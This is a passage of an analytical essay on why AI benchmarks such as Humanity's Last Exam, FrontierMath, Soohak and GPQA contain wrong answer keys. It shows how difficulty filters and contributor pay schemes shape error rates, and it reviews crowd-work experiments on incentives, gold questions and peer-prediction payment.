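| Phan and colleagues | Whole exam | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer | 18%, or 25% with one dissenter |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Any repair, including to the explanation | 46% |
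| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only | Repair to the wording or answer | About 26% (estimated from scores) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 in physics | Answer incorrect or unphysical | 16% |

All of the auditors may have been biased. The organizers have a reason to want a low figure, and FutureHouse was also demonstrating its agent. Zhai and colleagues used models to help with repairs, so their corrected answers may be skewed toward the answers models tend to produce. Still, every estimate of the share of questions with flaws that could change a score lies between 15% and 30%. If the share is 15%, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 85%.

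Wrong answer keys also distort the exam's measure of honesty. Models must state their confidence in each answer, and a well-calibrated model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The organizers reported that models were badly overconfident. Zhai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the questions whose wording or answers they corrected. Much of its apparent overconfidence on those questions had come from being sure of correct answers that were marked wrong. A developer who trained a model against the original keys would teach it to be less confident in correct answers.

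### How a difficulty filter collects wrong answers

Keeping only the questions that models fail can raise the share with wrong answers, even when every author is honest. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and get the answer wrong on 50 of them. Models solve 90% of the other 950, so the filter removes 855 and keeps 95. On the 50 with wrong answers, a model that answers correctly doesn't match the answer key, so the filter counts it as a failure and keeps the question. That leaves 145 questions, of which 50, or 34%, have the wrong answer.

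In general, if a share $w$ of the submissions have wrong keys and models solve a share $s$ of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

$$\frac{w}{w+(1-w)(1-s)}$$

| Sound questions that models solve | Wrong keys after filtering, if 1% of submissions are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% | 34% |
| 95% | 17% | 51% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% |

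So the problem grows as models improve, even if question writers are just as careful. A filter that did little harm with a weak model can fill a test with mistakes when it uses a strong one.

Review after the filter helps, but it has to be very accurate. To bring the share of wrong keys in the example back down to 5%, reviewers would have to find 45 of the 50 wrong keys without throwing out any sound questions.

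The formula assumes that no model ever makes the same mistake as the author. If a model made the author's mistake on ten of the 50 wrong-key questions, the filter would drop those ten, and the share of wrong-key questions would be 30% instead of 34%.

The exam's numbers make the effect plausible. The models failed the question in about 19% of the 70,000 attempts. If they failed every question with a wrong answer key, wrong keys in 3% of attempts would have produced an error rate of 16% among the questions sent to reviewers, close to the organizers' estimate for the finished exam. Wrong keys in 5.4% of attempts would have produced FutureHouse's figure of 29%. This is only a rough check, because question writers could revise a question and try again, and reviewers later rejected most of the questions that the models failed.

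One of the repaired questions shows how a model can fail despite correct reasoning. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft the text while the larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question asks what fraction of the draft is accepted if the same model does both jobs. In theory the fraction is 1, and a model that applied the theory correctly would probably give that answer. The author's answer was "less than 1", because running the method on real chips introduces small numerical differences.

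*From Small to Large* (2026) measures the effect more directly, using medical questions on which even the mid-ranked DeepSeek V4 models scored about 87%. Twelve models all missed 107 of the questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. In 59 of these 94 cases, an AI auditor that couldn't see the models' answers flagged the key, and a second AI reviewer told to defend the key also rejected it. If someone had kept only the questions that all twelve models missed, at least 55% of those questions would have had doubtful keys. The AI reviewers may share some of the tested models' mistakes, so the true figure could be lower.

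Agreement among models is also useful to anyone running a filter. A question that models fail with many different answers is probably just hard, but if most of them give the same "wrong" answer, an expert should spend much longer than five minutes checking the answer key. OpenAI used a similar idea when it audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model often failed.

### Did the prize money cause the errors?

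FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail. Ríos also traces them to the rule for selecting questions. That rule is separate from the prizes and would have let in wrong answers even if no prizes had been offered.

The prize could still have made matters worse. With the figures in the example, an author who learns that every model disagrees with her answer has a 34% chance of being wrong. She could spend an hour checking, but if she finds a mistake, she will probably have to withdraw the question and lose her chance at $5,000 and a place on the paper. If she doesn't check, the reviewers may not either. A flat fee on acceptance would also tempt her not to check.

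The filter also magnifies the effect of any carelessness that the prize encourages. If the prize raised the share of submissions with wrong answer keys from 5% to 6%, the share among questions that pass the filter would rise from 34% to 39%.

Authors still had reasons to be careful, because the organizers ranked questions partly on quality and many authors were staking their professional reputations on their work. None of the audits compares prize-winning questions with the rest, and such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the organizers picked the winners partly because they seemed good. A proper test would offer prizes to a randomly chosen half of the authors and put everyone's questions through the same filter.

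Among the questions that didn't pass Zhai and colleagues' first check, 37% of the mathematics answers were invalid, almost the same as the 38% in biology and medicine. Mathematics should have fewer errors, since biology is full of exceptions and disputed findings. It may still have fewer overall, because the comparison leaves out the questions that passed. But the similarity suggests that difficult subject matter explains less than it might seem to, and that many of the errors are ordinary mistakes that a competent second person could have found.

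Light review is therefore a large part of the explanation. It let wrong answers through at the stage where the filter had made them most common. If a second expert needed two hours per question at $100 an hour, independently solving the final 2,500 questions to check the answers would have cost $500,000, as much as the whole prize pool. The organizers might have got a better exam by spending half of the pool on checking and accepting fewer questions.

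The evidence suggests that the errors came mainly from the difficulty filter and the light review. The prize may also have contributed, but its effect hasn't been measured. A filter doesn't have to produce this many errors, since Soohak, a later mathematics benchmark that also filtered for difficulty, had a lower share of its questions flagged.

Buyers of training environments can have the same problem if they ask for tasks that the current model always fails. A simple defense is to require at least one successful rollout, as several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want, because a task with a wrong answer key will usually fail that test. The rule also excludes some sound but very hard tasks, which matters little in training but makes it much less suitable for an exam meant to measure what models can't yet do. Even in training, a rollout sometimes happens to match a wrong key, so the task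 is accepted and the model is rewarded for the mistake.

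## Soohak, INCLUDE-2.0 and GPQA, where pay follows difficulty, volume or independent checks

Soohak, a mathematics benchmark built for a South Korean government competition between AI developers, paid question authors from a price list rather than awarding prizes. The stronger the models that failed a question, the more its author earned, up to about a hundred times the lowest price. INCLUDE-2.0, a collection of exam questions in 91 languages, pays contributors by the number of questions they deliver. GPQA, a science test from 2023, based writers' bonuses on whether experts in the field got the question right and skilled people from other fields got it wrong.

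### Soohak's price list

The call for questions, Nova-Math's *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark*, offered $36 for an easy question, $72 for a medium one, $326 for a hard one and $3,623 for a "Challenge" question that current AI could not solve. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers sorted the submissions. A question passed the first gate if small open models failed it and the second if mid-sized ones failed it too. It reached the Challenge set only if every large open model on the panel, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, failed it. The organizers paid for accepted questions from a $260,000 pool until each category was full, and paid nobody more than $20,000. Contributors could take money, authorship of the paper or both.

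Soohak's top price is eleven times the next one down, so if one large model can only just solve a mathematician's problem, she has a strong reason to keep working on it until that model fails. She might add a deeper idea or rely on a more obscure theorem. A mistake in her answer would also make the model appear to fail, as with Humanity's Last Exam, and could raise her pay if nobody noticed.

The organizers can't have paid the top price very often. They bought 112 of the Challenge set's 340 questions in bulk from the platform ScienceBench. At $3,623 each, the other 228 would have cost about $826,000, more than three times the whole pool. Most of the people who wrote them must have earned less or accepted authorship of the paper instead of money.

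### Who earned the money

Of the 101 people who submitted questions through Soohak's own system, 86 had at least one accepted. The five invited contributors who submitted the most were all students. They sent in 434 questions, most of which passed only the first gate. If all 434 had been accepted at $36 per question, the students would have earned about $3,100 each on average, less than the price of one Challenge question. None of them was among the five top earners, who were mostly faculty members and received $68,000 in total.

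About 6% of the successful contributors received at least 26% of the money. The other 81 averaged at most about $2,400. People who found the project through its website earned the least, and their top three earners received $1,703 in total.

The cap probably made some difference, because five Challenge questions at full price bring $18,115 and a sixth would exceed the limit. But the top five averaged $13,600, so it can't have limited all of them. The organizers also let only selected faculty, postdocs, PhD students and a few olympiad medalists submit Challenge questions, which contributed to the concentration.

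Different people earned the most money and submitted the most questions. At the top price, 19 questions would account for the whole $68,000. If the organizers accepted most of the students' 434 submissions, those would make up around half of Soohak-Mini, a companion set of 702 easier questions. A buyer worried that a few people's habits will dominate its data should therefore count each person's questions as well as their payments.

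### What the prices encouraged people to write

Son and colleagues interviewed contributors, particularly those who had supplied many questions, and concluded that the scheme had created an "incentive misalignment". Original problems in the style of a mathematics contest take a long time to invent. Models often solved them anyway, because they can apply more advanced mathematics than the teenagers who enter contests, so the writers received low pay. Questions built from specialized research papers earned high pay more reliably.

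Writers of the easier questions commonly took an existing contest problem, kept its central trick and changed the numbers or the setting. For the Challenge set, some writers drew on unpublished results known to specialists. Others used niche papers, and increasingly had to combine several as models got better at searching. Such questions can be hard because the model hasn't seen the relevant mathematics, rather than because the reasoning is difficult. A bookkeeper paid by the same rule might write about an obscure customs form instead of the receipts that people commonly misread.

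Contributors to Soohak's own system had to declare that they had written their questions without AI, and the organizers banned several people for trying to submit AI-written ones. They also invited the five prolific students to their office to confirm that the students' questions were their own. Checking in person works for five people who can get to the office, but a vendor with thousands of remote contractors would need another method.

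### Errors found and errors missed

Two reviewers compared the models' solutions with each author's. When a model's solution coherently supported a different answer, they asked the author to look again. This led to 87 corrections. An outside organization then examined a random sample and flagged about 5% of the questions. Son and colleagues treat 5% as an upper limit on serious errors because some of the flags reflected ambiguities or the evaluators' own misunderstandings.

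That seems too confident. Outside evaluators can miss errors as well as report errors that aren't there, and a sample of the whole collection is mostly the easier questions. The organizers also count a model's agreement with the author as evidence that an answer is right. The panel can't provide this evidence for the Challenge questions from their own system, because every large open model on the panel had to fail them.

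The organizers made a separate test from 99 of the questions they had rejected as contradictory or incomplete. A model scores on this test only if it explains what is wrong with the question.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, is a good reason to distrust low estimates of error rates. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, and that by October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure, a month later, was 42%. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, out of 350. Seven of the deleted problems were among the 50 hardest.

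Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and says the corrections raised every model's score but left the rankings much the same. Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it, either. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first public example contained a nonsensical formula, an error the problem's writer then confirmed.

The pay may have made careful checking less attractive. Epoch AI's advertisement *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, evidently for this project, offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 per question, depending on difficulty. Epoch expected a typical writer to make about $10,000 a month, so roughly $8,000 of it would come from finishing questions. Writers also had to review one another's questions, but the advertisement mentions no bonus for that. A writer who spent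 a day checking a colleague's proof would have had less time to write her own questions, each worth hundreds of dollars. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts hasty reviews under these terms. However, the advertisement was for at most three writers, and other contributors may have had different contracts, so these terms can't explain the 42% by themselves.

Experts make such errors even when no money is at stake. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions without pay in spring 2026, most of them during a workshop in Leipzig. The submission system accepted a question only if at most three of five models solved it. Contributors could read one another's questions and the models' attempts, and their discussions exposed several errors. An AI review after the workshop still led to 12 revised questions and three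 deletions. Four more answers were corrected later, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. About 7% of the questions therefore still had a wrong answer or a problem serious enough for removal after mathematicians had discussed them.

### INCLUDE-2.0 and pay by volume

Contributors to INCLUDE-2.0 collect questions from existing school exams, professional qualifications and tests such as driving exams. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, let them choose between money and co-authorship. For up to 2,000 questions, the payment is

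$$P = N(r+b)m$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $r$ is the basic rate. The rate is $0.50 for a delivery of 300 to 500 questions, $0.60 for up to 800, $0.65 for up to 1,200 and $0.70 for up to 2,000. The bonus $b$ is $0.05 if someone has to parse the exam papers by hand, and otherwise zero. The multiplier $m$ is 1.05 for one or two subjects and 1.10 for more. Above 2,000 questions, the contributor gets only $50 for each further thousand, or five cents a question.

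The table assumes one or two subjects and no manual parsing.

| Questions delivered | Total pay | Average per question |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $158 | $0.53 |
| 500 | $263 | $0.53 |
| 501 | $316 | $0.63 |
| 800 | $504 | $0.63 |
| 1,200 | $819 | $0.68 |
| 1,201 | $883 | $0.74 |
| 2,000 | $1,470 | $0.74 |
| 3,000 | $1,520 | $0.51 |
| 5,000 | $1,620 | $0.32 |
| 10,000 | $1,870 | $0.19 |

The higher rate applies to the whole delivery, so the 501st question adds $53 to the payment. Someone who has found 490 good questions gains $58 by adding 11 doubtful ones. Above 2,000 questions, the incentive reverses. One person who delivers 4,000 questions earns $1,570, but two people who deliver 2,000 each earn $2,940 between them, so splitting a large collection with a friend raises the total payment. The drop in the rate also suits a project that needs many languages and regions more than another thousand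 questions from the same place.

The smaller bonuses also have odd effects. For a contributor who submits 2,000 questions, adding a third subject earns another $70, with no minimum number of questions from that subject. The bonus for parsing exam papers by hand works out to about $3 an hour if it takes an extra minute per question. Contributors paid in money will therefore prefer papers that software can read, so the dataset may leave out some of the languages with the fewest clean documents online.

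The formula does not reward accuracy. This is less dangerous than it would be for a training environment, where a grader for an expense claim, for example, has no original to be compared with. Here, an examining body has usually checked the answer already, and a native speaker can compare the copy with the original paper. Because most of what the contributor adds can be checked, a buyer can pay for quantity and reject bad copies.

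### GPQA and pay for agreement

David Rein and colleagues wanted questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts could answer but clever non-experts couldn't, even with a web search. Two experts in the question writer's field and three skilled non-experts tried each question. The writer's bonus grew with the number of experts who chose the intended answer and the number of non-experts who didn't. The non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers, and they spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question. Without that incentive they might have guessed, which would have made even easy questions look hard.

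The sums in this example are invented. A writer gets $20 for a question, $25 for each expert who matches her answer key and $20 for each non-expert who misses it. If she writes a sound, difficult question that both experts solve and all three non-experts fail, she earns $20 + $50 + $60, or $130. Under the stricter version in the last column, she gets the non-expert bonuses only if both experts match the key.

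| Question | Experts who match | Non-experts who miss | Pay, bonuses added up | Pay, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and hard | 2 | 3 | $130 | $130 |
| Sound but easy | 2 | 0 | $70 | $70 |
| Ambiguous | 1 | 2 | $85 | $45 |
| Wrong answer key | 0 | 3 | $80 | $20 |

The experts' answers distinguish the first row from the last, which a rule that pays only when people or models fail can't do. But if the two kinds of bonus are added together, a question with a wrong key still earns more than an easy one with a correct key, because the non-experts miss it too. The stricter version removes this advantage.

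Across all the questions that Rein's team collected, experts matched the answer key 65% of the time and non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. In about a quarter of the cases where experts disagreed with the key, they acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the experts' figure to 74%. GPQA Diamond, the 198-question set most people now use, consists of the questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake.

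Later checks of GPQA Diamond found few errors. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 experts review it, most with relevant doctorates, and marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the original question writers. For several of these questions, one of GPQA's own validators had already expressed doubt. However, the experts worked from a version of the question writer's solution, which makes mistakes harder to notice than when solving the question from scratch.

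*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for suspicious patterns in models' answers, such as weak models guessing while strong models agree on an option that the answer key marks wrong. It flagged six of 165 GPQA questions. These questions may not have errors, since GPQA's wrong options were designed to look plausible.

Models' scores also suggest that few of the answers in GPQA's key are wrong. GPQA was clearly saturated by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. A model with that score disagrees with the key on only about seven of the 198 questions. But the questions have been public for three years, so the model may have memorized some of the answers, including mistaken ones.

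GPQA's error rate of about 4% is well below the 15% to 30% in Humanity's Last Exam and the 42% in FrontierMath. Some of the difference comes from the format, since an expert can check a multiple-choice question in minutes, while a FrontierMath problem may take days. The rest probably comes from paying for checks. GPQA cost about $120,000, with experts earning close to $100 an hour. A typical question took roughly half an hour to write and an hour and a half to check, and each question in the Diamond set cost about $600, including the cost of rejected questions.

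### Shared mistakes and collusion

Two expert checks remove wrong answers very effectively if the experts make their mistakes independently. Suppose 10% of the submitted keys are wrong. Each expert matches a correct key 80% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. Both experts then match 64% of the correct keys but only 1% of the wrong ones, and the share of wrong keys among the accepted questions falls to

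$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.64} \approx 0.2\%$$

However, people trained in the same field may have learned the same misconception. If both experts share the writer's error on a fifth of the questions with wrong answer keys, 3.4% of the accepted questions have wrong keys. Adding validators from the same background would do little to reduce that share.

Multiple choice also lets experts agree on the answer to a flawed question. In one GPQA question about quantum computing, a validator noticed faulty wording, and the intended option also contained an algebraic error. A physicist could still identify that option by ruling out the others. An expert who recognizes the writer's mistake can also pick the answer the writer probably intended. If her bonus depends on matching the key, she has a financial reason to pick that answer over the one she believes. Some payment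 schemes try to reward honest judgments when nobody has a reliable key.

Writers and validators could also cheat together. GPQA's experts checked one another's questions, and in a narrow field two of them may know each other. If they exchange answer keys, both collect the bonuses for agreement without solving anything. The non-experts don't prevent this, because they will also get a question wrong if its key is nonsensical. A buyer can make collusion harder by assigning validators at random, hiding names and asking for written reasoning before anyone sees the key. It could also include questions with deliberately wrong keys and check which validators agree with those keys.

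An expense task would also need someone who tries to cheat the grader, because if two other bookkeepers complete the task and pass, the buyer learns only that the grader accepts honest work. The buyer could pay this attacker $50 for each loophole, and pay the author $100 if the attacker reports none. But if the two can talk, the author can offer the attacker $75 to keep quiet about a loophole, which leaves each of them $25 better off than if the attacker had reported it.

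## Experiments on pay and quality in crowd work

Soohak, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam each used only one way to pay, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the questions, the reviewers or the filter. Researchers who study crowd work can isolate the effect of pay more easily. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for small sums, they can randomly assign hundreds of workers to different payments for the same ten-minute task and compare the results.

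### Raising the price of a task

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied how much they paid Mechanical Turk workers to put images in the right order. Workers did more tasks when the rate rose from one cent to ten, but they were no more accurate. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, in which people who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them.

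In a second experiment, which used word puzzles, the form of payment mattered more than the amount. Workers paid for completing a quota did better work, for less money, than workers paid an equivalent piece rate. A flat fee for an accepted environment resembles the quota, since an author who submits a mostly finished grader gets nothing.

Higher pay seems to attract workers and keep them. Literat collected 4,200 pieces of writing and drawing on Mechanical Turk and found that higher pay and bonuses led more people to accept the task. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023) paid 225 people either the US minimum wage or double that rate. Fewer of the better-paid people dropped out, and in this case they were also more accurate. A laboratory that can't find enough tax lawyers should expect a higher fee to help, but it has less reason to expect the fee to make each lawyer write a better grader.

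### Can a small payment be worse than none?

In *Pay Enough* (1998), an early version of an article published in 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a university entrance test. Every student received 60 shekels for coming. Three of the four groups also earned money for each correct answer. The lowest rate was a tenth of a shekel, or about three US cents.

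| Pay per correct answer | Average correct, out of 50 | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

The smallest payment also produced the worst results when 90 pairs of high-school students collected door to door for charity. Pairs who received nothing brought in 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for those who could keep 1% and 219 for those who could keep 10%.

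Employers may not expect a small payment to reduce performance. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 other students one shekel for each correct answer by a test-taker, and let them decide whether to give the test-taker a tenth of it. 87% chose to pay, which would have left each of them with about 21 shekels instead of 28, based on the averages in the table.

The result is less certain than its fame suggests. If the small payment had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one between the first two groups would turn up about 9% of the time. Much of the difference also comes from students who hardly tried. Among those with at least 16 correct answers, the averages were 33.1 and 30.7, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

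A much larger experiment found the opposite. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort*, had 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes, for a flat $1. A bonus of one cent per 100 points, typically worth 15 to 25 cents, raised output by 33%. A rate ten times higher added only another 7%. A bonus of about two cents in total still raised output by 24%. Academics who forecast the results expected output under this smallest bonus to be, on average, about 12% lower than it was.

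The tasks may explain the disagreement. Students collecting for charity already have a good reason to work, which a token payment could weaken, while people pressing keys have no such reason. Environment authors probably fall between the two. A $5 bonus for a grader that withstands an attack might annoy a careful accountant, and it is unlikely to persuade a careless one to spend another afternoon on the task.

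### When a bonus for quality helps

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen financial and social incentives for people rating the content of websites. Most made little difference. The two that clearly improved accuracy both combined money with a reason to think about what other workers would answer. In one, workers lost money if they disagreed with the others. The bonuses were only three cents on top of 30 cents in base pay, so the experiment couldn't show what effect a large bonus would have.

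In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) offered bonuses of up to twice the base pay. In their main experiment, 1,000 workers proofread an article for $0.50. The researchers had planted 20 spelling mistakes in it, which let them measure quality exactly. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that others found, and they caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus.

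Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more mistakes. This contradicts Mason and Watts, and Ho and colleagues suspect the reason is that workers on Mechanical Turk are never sure they will be paid. An employer can reject their work, which costs them the fee and lowers the approval rating that other employers see, so they take more care when more money is at stake. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found a single mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer. The conditional bonus was still better value, at $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

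Ho and colleagues put this idea into a model in which a worker chooses the quality $q$ that maximizes

$$p \Pr(\text{base}\mid q) + b \Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

Here $p$ is the base pay, $b$ the bonus and $c(q)$ the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose an author will receive $400 for an accepted environment and $100 more if its grader survives an attack. She thinks another hour on the grader would raise her chance of acceptance from 80% to 90% and her chance of the bonus from 50% to 70%. That hour would add $40 + $20 = $60 to her expected pay. If she values her time at $50 an hour, she does the work, but neither the $40 nor the $20 would have been enough alone.

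The bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice. Five cents made little or no difference, but workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. The threshold for earning the bonus mattered less, since requiring workers to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes others had found worked about equally well. Requiring 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

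The kind of task mattered most. Ho and colleagues tested bonuses on four tasks and compared the results with how much people's work improved when they spent longer on it.

| Task | Workers | Workers who took longer | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | Found 0.42 more mistakes per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | Got 0.17 more pairs right per minute | Better than any unconditional payment |
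| Copying handwriting | 220 | Did no better | No clear effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | Did no better | No clear effect |

The handwriting was easy, and workers copied 95% of the words correctly without a bonus. The speech was harder, and workers without a bonus got 75% of the words right, but a bonus doesn't help people understand an accent they can't follow. Looking for loopholes in a grader seems closer to proofreading, because someone who tries for longer will usually find more. Knowing how an insurer handles an unusual claim is more like understanding the accent, so a buyer who needs that knowledge has to find someone who has it.

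A bonus can also improve quality by making workers believe that their employer can check their work, even if it can't. In experiments by Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and their co-authors, a piece rate raised both quantity and quality, although under multitask theory paying for quantity should make people neglect quality that nobody measures. The workers didn't know how well their employer could monitor them, and took the piece rate as a sign that it could do so well. An expert writing training environments might likewise assume that a laboratory offering a large bonus for sound graders can test them well. She may stop assuming this after a few bad graders have earned the bonus.

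Across economics, the evidence that financial incentives improve performance is weak. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) combined 1,568 estimates from 44 studies and corrected for publication bias, the tendency to publish results that look impressive. After the correction, the average effect was roughly zero in field experiments and small in laboratory experiments, where the correlation between incentives and performance was about 0.07.

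This average covers school grades, blood donations, games and jobs, so bonuses could still help on some tasks and do nothing on others. But it is also a reason for caution about Ho and colleagues' proofreading result, which was only just statistically significant. Their image experiment gave a clearer result.

### Gold questions for preference annotators

All of these bonuses depend on measuring quality. Employers can do this by hiding gold questions, which have known answers, among the real work. Workers don't know which questions are gold, so they have to take care with all of them to be sure of the bonus.

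AI developers pay preference annotators to read two answers from a language model and choose the better one. The developers then train models to produce the kind of answer that annotators prefer. An annotator who clicks at random adds noise to the training data, and one who always picks the longer answer does more harm, because the model learns to be long-winded.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 90 annotators each made nine judgments, two of them on gold questions. Anyone who got both gold questions right earned a bonus. For half of the annotators, the gold questions were attention checks like those common in surveys, which tell people what to choose. The others got real comparisons with a known answer. In both groups, people who passed were more accurate on the remaining seven questions, but the real comparisons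 separated good annotators from bad ones more effectively. Attention checks catch people who aren't reading, but not people who read both answers and then choose lazily.

However, two gold questions are a weak test of one person. If each question has two options, the chances of earning the bonus are as follows.

| Annotator | Both of 2 gold questions right | At least 8 of 10 right |
|---|---|---|
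| Guesses | 25% | 5% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64% | 68% |
| Right 90% of the time | 81% | 93% |

With two test questions, an annotator who guesses earns the bonus a quarter of the time, and one in five excellent annotators misses it. Using ten questions is much fairer, but the employer then pays for ten answers it already has.

A gold question also needs an answer that nearly everyone accepts. Many of the judgments that matter most for alignment lack one, such as whether a model should refuse a borderline medical request. If the developer picks an answer and pays annotators to match it, they have a reason to report what they think the developer wants. That is useful when the developer wants its own policy applied consistently, but it defeats the purpose of asking a variety of people for their opinions.

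### Paying for agreement

An employer who has no trusted answer to check work against can compare workers with one another. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same grader and report whether it is sound or flawed. Suppose also that half of all graders are flawed and that a careful reviewer is right 80% of the time. The simplest scheme pays each reviewer $10 if their reports agree.

Two careful reviewers are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of the graders and earn an average of $6.80 each. If one is careful and the other always answers "sound", they agree half the time and earn an average of $5 each. A reviewer whose partner is careful therefore earns $1.80 more by being careful too. If each reviewer values the effort of careful reading at less than that, both will keep doing it. Economists call this an equilibrium, since neither reviewer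 gains by changing her behavior alone.

But in another equilibrium, both reviewers always answer "sound". They agree every time and earn $10 for no work, so the buyer pays more without learning whether the graders are sound. A reviewer who starts reading the graders will only lose money.

Peer prediction is a family of schemes that pay people according to how well their answers predict the answers of others. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a version that removes the reward for blind agreement. It gives both reviewers several graders and subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

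$$\text{pay} = 10 \times (S - D)$$

$S$ is how often the two reviewers agree about the same grader. $D$ is how often one reviewer's answer about a grader matches the other's answer about a different grader, which can only be a coincidence. For careful reviewers, $S$ is 68% and $D$ is 50%, so each earns $1.80. For reviewers who always answer "sound", both are 100%, so each earns nothing.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's assumptions, reviewers earn at least as much in the careful, honest equilibrium as in any other. One assumption is that the quality of the work is the only shared information reviewers can base their answers on. Two reviewers violate it if they both paste every grader into the same chatbot and copy its verdict. They then always agree about the same grader, while their answers still differ from one grader to the next.

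| What both reviewers do | $S$ | $D$ | Simple scheme | With the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 68% | 50% | $6.80 | $1.80 |
| Always answer "sound" | 100% | 100% | $10 | $0 |
| Flip coins | 50% | 50% | $5 | $0 |
| Copy the same chatbot | 100% | 50% | $10 | $5 |

The last row assumes that the chatbot calls half of the graders flawed. It doesn't have to be right about any of them. Two reviewers could earn the same $5 by agreeing to answer "flawed" whenever the task's title has an even number of letters.

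The payment also varies a lot. For careful reviewers who share a single grader, it averages $1.80 with a standard deviation of nearly $7, and is sometimes negative. Averaging over a hundred graders would reduce the standard deviation to about 70 cents per grader. To compensate a reviewer for work that costs her $5, the buyer would also have to raise the 10 in the formula to at least 28.

### Answers more common than people expect

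Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in *Science* in 2004, is meant for questions on which honest people disagree. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The scheme rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. That second part of the score is

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

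where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose a buyer asks a few hundred bookkeepers whether people at their firms often submit claims without a receipt. On average, they predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or +0.47. If the average prediction for "no" is 75%, each "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, even though "no" is the majority answer.

The scheme relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about others. A bookkeeper who sees missing receipts every week will think they are more common than other bookkeepers do. She therefore expects the others to underestimate how many will say "yes", so her honest answer, "yes", has the best expected score. Someone who has never seen a missing receipt expects them to overestimate it, so "no" has the best expected score. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if there are enough respondents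 and they start from similar beliefs.

The truth serum could help with realism, one of the qualities that a buyer of environments can't easily check. Few bookkeepers will work through the logarithms, though, and the rest will have to trust the buyer that honest answers earn more. That trust may be enough, because the other successful incentive in Shaw and colleagues' experiment was based on the truth serum, and probably few of the workers had mastered the formula.

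### Answers written by AI

All three ways of paying for honesty assume that a person is doing the work. For their 2023 paper *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts of medical research and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model.

A larger follow-up with other colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the share at about 30% when workers received no instructions about model use. Asking them not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked participants on a research platform whether they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had.

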